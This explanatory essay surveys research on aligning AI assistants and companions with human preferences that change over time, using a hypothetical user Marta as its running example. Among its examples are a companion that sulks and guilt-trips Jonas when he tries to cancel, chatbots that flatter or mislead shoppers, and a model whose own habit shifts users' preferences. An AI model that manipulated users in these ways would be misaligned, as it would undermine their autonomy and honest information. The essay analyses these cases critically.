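Marta couldn't have filled in the table before she subscribed, because she didn't know what a year with a companion would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what some experiences, such as being a parent, are like until they have them, so they can't work out beforehand how much they will value them.

Pettigrew replies that we can be uncertain about our own future values, just as we are uncertain about the weather, and can use other people's experience to estimate them. Suppose that 10% of parents score being a parent at 10, 60% score it at 3 and 30% score it at −12. Someone who thinks he is a typical case can expect

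0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8.

He can compare this with the score he gives to life without children.

Paul objects that a person who decides like this isn't making the decision herself, and that her future is determined by "Big Data or Big Morality". Pettigrew answers that the figures are evidence about his own future values, whereas copying the majority's moral opinions would replace his values. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects instead that figures for parents in general may not hold for adoptive parents, gay parents, or parents with little family nearby. Pettigrew could belong to many such groups, and she thinks that someone who can't rule out that these groups differ from parents in general doesn't know enough to base his decision on the overall figure.

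The company that makes the companion could have much better figures than Marta could find herself. It might know how people who subscribed after moving to a new city felt a year later. If it published these figures, she could take them into account and still decide for herself, and I think Paul should mind that arrangement least. Paul's complaint would have much more force if the company used the figures to decide for Marta. Trying the companion for a month wouldn't adequately replace the figures, since some people in the British trial described earlier came to like their chatbot less while wanting it more.

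### Agreed standards for the companion's role

Under each of these answers, the companion should find the right preferences and serve them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an assistant should instead meet standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. We judge doctors and lawyers partly this way. A good lawyer has to learn what her client wants, but what she may do for him doesn't depend only on that.

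They suggest what such standards might include for a general-purpose assistant. It shouldn't be too sure that it knows what a person wants, or assume that her preferences in one setting hold in another. When a choice is hard, it should help her make an informed decision and not pretend to know which option is better. It should recognise that her values can take priority over her immediate requests. It should let those values change without manipulating or restricting her, and respect other people's values too.

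On this view, the companion doesn't have to work out whether the January Marta or the December Marta is the real one. It can write a truthful excuse and perhaps mention that in the spring she said these friends mattered to her. Her friends also count in their own right, whereas in the other answers they matter only as far as some version of Marta cares about them.

Preferences remain useful as information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the ratings used in RLHF are already often judgments about a standard, since developers ask raters whether an answer is helpful or truthful, not whether they personally want it. These questions can have different answers. Most users might enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories and still think, all things considered, that it shouldn't generate them. Most might also enjoy a companion that sulks when they go out, without thinking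 that companies should sell one.

Written standards can also enter training more directly, as in *constitutional AI*, where a model criticises its own answers by those standards, revises them, and then trains on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this a step in the right direction because it makes the standards explicit. Publishing the standards would also let outsiders argue with them, which nobody can do when they are implicit in the millions of learned numbers in a reward model.

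An obvious objection is that standards like these are too vague. Everyone can agree that a companion shouldn't manipulate people and still disagree about whether an affectionate message at six on Thursdays is manipulation. People may also want different things from different products. Someone who buys a companion may think it isn't the companion's role to urge her to see her friends, just as she wouldn't expect a novel to do that.

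Another difficulty is that AI systems may influence the people whose views set the standards. A generation that grows up with AI companions that sulk may come to see sulking as normal and approve of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the people most directly affected by a harm should sometimes have more say, because they tend to know more about it. Here that might include former users and the friends of users. Giving them more say would help, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

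Standards still have an advantage over preferences in Marta's case. A companion can shift what she wants within weeks, just when its maker stands to gain. A public agreement about what companions may do changes more slowly because many people would have to change their minds. People can also agree on how a companion should behave without agreeing on whether Marta ought to have gone out.

### How the change came about

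Agreed standards would need to cover influence, and for that it may help to ask how a person's preferences changed, regardless of what they changed into. Marta's colleague Jonas also ended the year preferring his companion to his friends, but his preferences changed in a different way from hers. Marta had wanted to get better at talking about her feelings and thought a companion might help. In June she stopped using it for a month to see what she missed, then went back to it. Jonas's companion replied with a sad message whenever he mentioned an evening out. When he tried to cancel his subscription, it told him that it would be lonely without him.

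Many people would say that something went wrong in Jonas's case but not in Marta's, although the two now want the same thing. If so, the difference lies in how their preferences changed. A plausible test is how far the person directed the change, and whether they could have slowed, stopped or reversed it along the way. A change that passes this test is often called *legitimate*, just as a government can be legitimate because of how it came to power, whether or not we like its policies.

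This approach has the large advantage that nobody has to decide whether preferring a companion is good or bad. It also explains why people accept some very deep changes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people sometimes change their values on purpose, for instance by practising an art form to appreciate it better.

But the test doesn't fit every case. Alice deliberately gave up the power to change course when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, and many people would find that reasonable. Someone whose values change after a bereavement didn't direct the change, but it would be odd to call it illegitimate. There are also people between Marta and Jonas who never decided to change. They accepted a companion that an app suggested, and each evening they spent at home made the next one a little more likely.

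I think the test is more useful as a limit on designers than as a definition of acceptable change. Somebody designed the sad messages and could have left them out, which isn't true of the bereavement. But a fair process can still end badly. Marta may lose her friends after a year of careful choices, and anyone who judges only the process has to accept that outcome.

A system can also do harm by preventing a good change. An assistant could do this by relying on outdated preferences, but it could also do it with current information. Suppose the companion gives Marta a weekly score for calm, and she starts to plan her life around it. Thursdays with friends are noisy and end late, so they lower her score. The score doesn't record that a friend relied on her or that they laughed until midnight. She gradually pays less attention to such things, and once she stops going, she no longer has the experiences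 that could show her what the score leaves out.

Scores help Marta compare one month with another, and they could help a doctor spot a decline. The risk grows as a system gets better at raising the score, because a less effective one would still sometimes send her to a bad party, where she might discover something she likes.

The system may have harmed Marta even if she loses nothing she wants. We would object to a government that kept people from trying new ways of life, even if it kept them content, because people have often been wrong about what is worth wanting and need the freedom to discover their mistakes. If that is a good reason to limit governments, it also seems a good reason to limit systems that manage much of someone's day.

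### Five conditions on influence

Kanwal and Tran try to make ideas like these precise enough for engineers to use. They want a system to improve people's lives, as best it can estimate, but only in ways that meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | What it could mean for Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system shouldn't create much lasting conflict between her wants, goals, commitments and values | Evenings at home shouldn't undermine her commitment to being a good friend |
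| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she shouldn't think that a readily available alternative would have been better | She should approve of the year when she looks back |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences shouldn't move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some comparison system | The companion shouldn't turn her against Thursdays within weeks |
| Epistemic integrity | Her factual beliefs shouldn't become less accurate | The companion shouldn't let her think that her friends have stopped inviting her |
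| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open | It should make it easy for her to go back to her friends |

The condition on beliefs is probably the easiest to defend, because it doesn't require anyone to judge Marta's values. Kanwal and Tran limit it to factual errors and exclude moral disagreements. In earlier research, they found that mistaken folk theories can shape what students want from their education, and that correcting the mistakes changes what the students want.

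Reflective endorsement gives much less protection than its name suggests, because the person judges the change by the preferences she ends up with. In December, Marta would judge her new preferences by those same preferences, so a companion that had won her over completely would easily pass the test. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the test could instead require her approval over a longer period, but that helps only if she sometimes has doubts.

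The condition therefore depends on the limit on influence, which compares her preferences with those she would have had under another system. Suppose the companion moves Marta's preferences one point away from those, on some scale. There are two limits, one on the gap at any moment and one on the sum of the weekly gaps. Kanwal and Tran describe the first as a limit on speed, but as they write it, it limits only the size of the gap. The largest gap is one point whether the companion moves her in the first week or gradually over a year. The sum over 52 weeks is 52 for the sudden change and 26.5 for the gradual one.

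The total has a drawback too, because a lasting change adds to it every week. Over a long enough period, any lasting change would break the limit, including one that Marta had sought. The limit would then forbid much of what people want from a tutor or a therapist.

The result also depends on what the companion is compared with. It has changed Marta a great deal if she would have made friends without it, but perhaps hardly at all if she would have spent those evenings alone in front of the television. For teaching, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing a system with a human tutor. They concede that comparing it with no intervention is the wrong test where a person's existing path involves harm such as addiction or discrimination. The Marta who can't climb the stairs may be such a case, since leaving her preferences undisturbed would leave her at home.

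They don't say how large the limits should be or how to measure someone's preferences well enough to apply them, and they present the five conditions as one possible set. They think the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence. An app that converts recipes from cups to grams hardly needs them, while a companion that remembers everything Marta tells it and talks to her every evening would have to meet the strictest version.

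## Ways to learn preferences that keep moving

Besides respecting limits, a companion like Marta's needs a current idea of what she wants. If developers pool judgments from different months as if preferences had stayed the same, that idea goes out of date. Researchers have proposed several remedies, each suited to a different kind of change.

### Subtracting a shared change in standards

Suppose a company updates its chatbot every month, and between January and July the share of answers that users reject rises from 15% to 24%. The updates may have made the chatbot worse, or users may have become harder to please. If the company also kept showing users some older, unchanged chatbots, and rejections of those rose by 8 points, the updates can account for only about 1 point of the 9-point rise.

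Chen and colleagues tried this correction on Chatbot Arena votes for 18 unchanged models, each with at least 10,000 votes. For each model, they used only pairs that didn't include it to estimate how much harsher visitors became from month to month, then subtracted that estimate from the votes on the model's own pairs. Before the correction, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for 17 of the 18 models. A company that looked only at its own ratings would have thought its model was deteriorating. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall.

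The correction works only for changes that affect all models alike. If people get better at spotting padding, they will turn against wordy models faster than against terse ones. Subtracting the average change would then make the wordy models seem to have got worse. The old models also keep receiving new requests, which may be harder, so Chen and colleagues suggest that saved answers to fixed requests would make a stricter reference.

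Developers can avoid much of this problem by asking people to compare answers. A person deciding whether a letter is good enough has to judge it against a standard in her head, which can move. She doesn't need that standard to choose between two letters in front of her. That would explain why Arena visitors kept ranking models in much the same way while rejecting more answers. Absolute ratings can also drift upwards. Chen and colleagues cite an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

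Comparisons don't help if the ranking changes. If the schoolteacher comes to prefer short letters, her old picks are as misleading as her old ratings. Her picks also don't show whether she finds either letter acceptable, so Chen and colleagues recommend asking people both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. They add that "not all drift should be removed", since a chatbot that meets only the teacher's 2023 standard is of little use to her in 2026. A company needs the figure corrected for drift to see whether its product changed, and the uncorrected figure to see whether people are happy with it.

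### Giving recent judgments more weight

When rankings change, developers can trust recent judgments more than old ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add this to direct preference optimisation. They multiply each comparison's contribution to the training by

γ^(*T* − *t* − 1),

where *T* is the present, *t* is when the person made the judgment, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Judgments from the latest period have a weight of 1. If a period is a month and γ is 0.9, a judgment made a year before those has a weight of 0.9¹², or about 0.28.

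Suppose teachers preferred long letters for two years and then all switched to short ones, and the developer collects the same number of comparisons every month. The last column below shows how many months after the switch it takes for judgments in favour of short letters to outweigh those in favour of long ones.

| Monthly weight (γ) | Weight of a judgment one year older than the latest | Months until short letters win |
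|---|---|---|
| 1 (all count equally) | 1 | 25 |
| 0.95 | 0.54 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 0.07 | 4 |

A low γ lets the chatbot adapt quickly but discards much of the information in older judgments. With a γ of 0.8, even an endless record carries only as much weight as five months of new judgments, so a passing fashion could change the chatbot's behaviour. Some apparent changes of mind, including most of those in the American panel surveys, are only temporary fluctuations.

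Son and colleagues tested their method on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, using preference changes they had constructed. In one experiment, the preferred answers to survey questions about global issues shifted gradually from those of Americans to those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. The weighted method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary training. The gap reached 20 points when preferences changed abruptly and recently. When preferences stayed the same, both methods did equally well.

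The method worked on artificial changes in these experiments, but real ones may be less tidy. Developers also have to choose γ without knowing how fast people are changing, whereas in some of the experiments the researchers calculated it from the date of the change. And the chatbot stops learning when training ends, so, as Son and colleagues acknowledge, future users will get a model aligned with past preferences.

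### Asking after the consequences are known

Even a recent judgment can be mistaken from the start. A shopper may give a chatbot a high rating because it told her a television has the 8K resolution she needs, then discover at home that the set doesn't. A developer who trains on ratings from the end of the chat rewards the chatbot for making products sound good.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, delay the rating until the evaluator knows the outcome. They simulate outcomes because real ones can take a long time and may harm people. The chatbot gives advice, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model works out what the customer would then learn about the purchase. An evaluator, also a language model in their training, then judges the advice. Even a simulation with errors can help. Its errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains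 nothing by misleading her about the outcome.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with help from a chatbot trained on either immediate ratings or ratings made after a simulated outcome. In the table, a purchase scores −1 if it lacks the feature the person needed and up to 1 if it is the cheapest suitable item. Buying nothing scores 0.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on delayed ratings |
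|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, based on buyers returning the item | 64% | 23% |

Straight after the chat, people liked the two chatbots about equally, so immediate ratings would have given the developers no reason to prefer the more honest one.

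The researchers told participants what to look for, such as 8K resolution, so everyone's preferences stayed fixed and the outcome showed whether the advice was good. Delayed ratings therefore work well for correcting false beliefs, but they work poorly when the system changes what people want. A companion that had changed Marta's preferences in its favor would still get a high rating from her after a year. Liang and colleagues also concede that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that develop in many stages over a long period, as the effects of a year with a companion would.

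### Updating a profile of each user

An assistant can also adapt to one person without retraining. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose training a range of behaviours in advance and switching between them according to how the user reacts. A cleaning robot could put tidiness first, then switch to avoiding disruption if its owner looks annoyed. They admit that such a system is always "one step behind", because it responds to the previous interaction and users adapt to the system in the meantime.

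Assistants based on language models usually learn preferences from old conversations or notes about them. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced a test of whether chatbots can recognise a user's latest preference, trace how it changed and recall why. Its successor, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), built 200 artificial users from more than a million real interactions on social media. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tracked changes in their preferences with 79.7% accuracy when it used a running summary of each user, 73.1% when it read the whole history, and 56.9% when it used a commercial memory product. The summary method needed only about a hundredth as much text as the full history, so more text doesn't always improve accuracy.

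Changes that users never announce are harder to track. In the test by Li and colleagues, the best of 25 models chose the answer that fit the user's current preference 52.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, but the researchers had kept only questions that several models got wrong without seeing the history. On a sample of 200 questions about changed preferences, two newer models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, scored 63.5% and 28.5%. They did no better when the researchers gave them only the relevant conversations, so the length of the history wasn't the main problem.

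Searching the history for relevant messages lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to between 40% and 43%, depending on the search method. The conversation about the new chief executive's promotion, for example, may not mention advice, so a search for messages about advice will tend to miss it.

An assistant may also detect that something has changed and fail to act on it. In *STALE*, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly 92% of the time when asked whether an old fact about the user still held, but only 30% of the time when the question was worded as if it did. These figures are for direct changes, such as moving to a new city. When the model had to infer that one change ruled out something else, as with the injured cyclist, the figures fell to 69% and 14%.

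The researchers also built a memory that reviews old entries whenever new information arrives, rather than when a question is asked. It raised the overall score of a much weaker model, GPT-4o mini, from 8.7% to 68%. But the model still adapted its advice in fewer than half the cases where the question gave no hint of the change.

Remembering outdated preferences can be worse than remembering none. In *TEPA* (2026), an assistant that added new entries to its memory but never withdrew old ones succeeded 13.8% of the time after users had reversed their preferences, compared with 83.7% for an assistant with no memory. Users gave fresh feedback in each session, which favoured the assistant with no memory. An assistant that withdrew outdated entries did about as well as the one with no memory.

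*When Context Changes* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 47.1% to 31.7% as the number of outdated preferences in a conversation rose from one to six. With one outdated preference, answers were right in 88 of 120 conversations, but in only 25 of 120 when the user later mentioned still thinking about the old choice. That mistake is understandable, because a person might also wonder whether the user had changed her mind back.

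Assistants also have to know where a preference applies. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), storing notes in files helped an assistant keep up with a changed preference, but didn't help it tell which situations the preference applied to. Even when the researchers told the assistant the right preference, it didn't always comply, and could still list three reasons for its answer to a user who wanted none.

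An assistant could easily avoid many of these failures by asking. If it hears that a user has a new job, it could check whether they still want long discussions. But most of the planned events that Li and colleagues studied changed people's preferences little, so asking after each one would usually bother people needlessly.

### When the system caused the change

Suppose a chatbot tends to write gushing letters to parents. For a year before its release, teachers who compare a gushing letter with a plain one pick the gushing one 40% of the time. After the release, they see gushing letters every day, and plain ones start to seem cold to them. The share of comparisons in which they pick the gushing letter rises by 2 percentage points a month and reaches 64% after a year. Without the chatbot, it would have stayed at 40%.

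If the developer gives all 24 months equal weight, the gushing letter gets 46.5% of the picks, so the next version learns to write plain ones. With a monthly weight of 0.9, its share rises to 52%, and the next version learns to gush. The weighting has worked as its designers intended, and has helped turn the chatbot's own habit into its training target.

The other methods don't prevent this. Asking teachers later won't help if parents have also got used to gushing letters and reply warmly. A personal profile would correctly record that the teacher now likes such letters, and the assistant would get a perfect score for tracking the change. Comparisons with old reference models could show that teachers' picks had shifted, but not that the chatbot had caused the shift.

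To find that out, the developer needs judgments from similar teachers who haven't used the chatbot, or who were randomly assigned a plainer version. If those teachers still pick the gushing letter 40% of the time, the other 24 points come from the chatbot's influence. Such comparisons get harder as a system spreads, because teachers who never use it still read letters from colleagues who do. They also don't settle whether the next version should write gushing letters. Teachers may have discovered that warmth works, and whether the change in their preferences is legitimate depends partly on how much control they had over it.

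*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) calls this problem "performative target shift": AI systems may change the preferences and values by which people evaluate them. It gives this as one reason alignment can't guarantee safety. That seems right, but a developer with a good comparison group could still detect a shift of 24 points.

### Aligning once or continually

If people keep changing, alignment may not be a job that developers can finish. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares it to raising a child or staying married, which people have to keep working at because everyone involved changes. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says that alignment is "not one and done", since social norms and research in ethics keep developing.

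The comparison with marriage is a good argument for maintaining alignment over time. But a spouse, like Derek's friend, keeps her own views, and a chatbot that learns from users' approval may not. The essay's example of failed alignment is the flattering version of GPT-4o, which developers had updated with fresh user feedback. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) warns that people may drift from their own ideal values through contact with AI systems. If so, developers have to keep checking what people want but can't just follow whatever people currently approve of.

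The best argument for aligning a system only once is that it stays as it was when its developers tested it. Users can't gradually train it to flatter them, and nobody can corrupt it with dishonest ratings. But it will go out of date, and if many people rely on it, it may hold them to old preferences. If an AI system might become too powerful for anyone to correct, its first target would have to be right. But that target needn't be a list of today's preferences. Under coherent extrapolated volition, the instruction stays the same, but its recommendations can change as people's wishes become clearer.

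Much of the disagreement is therefore about which parts of a system's behaviour should stay fixed. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for continual learning, describes continual alignment as minimising a sum. Leaving out an optional term for stored past preferences, it is

(mismatch with current preferences) + λ × (departure from earlier, approved behaviour).

If λ (lambda) is 0, the system follows the latest judgments, however much they have changed. If λ is very large, the system hardly changes after its first training, which is close to aligning it only once.

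A single λ for every preference is a poor compromise. The schoolteacher's chatbot should quickly learn that she now wants short letters, but a month of approving ratings shouldn't teach it to invent a group insurance policy to reassure parents. Developers could use a low λ for length and tone and a high one for honesty and for not pressuring people. Style preferences could then change from week to week, while the standards people have agreed on for an assistant's role would change only through public argument.

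Even the fixed part needs continuing support from outside the system. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a population of AI systems that keeps growing after people have lost control of it. If aligned systems grow 5% more slowly than the others in each of 50 rounds, and people treat all of them alike, the ratio of aligned systems to the others falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its starting value. Today's chatbots don't multiply by themselves, but companies face a milder version of this pressure. A company that trains its chatbot to be honest may lose customers to a rival whose chatbot flatters them, and it will find that standard hard to keep unless customers or regulators reward honesty.
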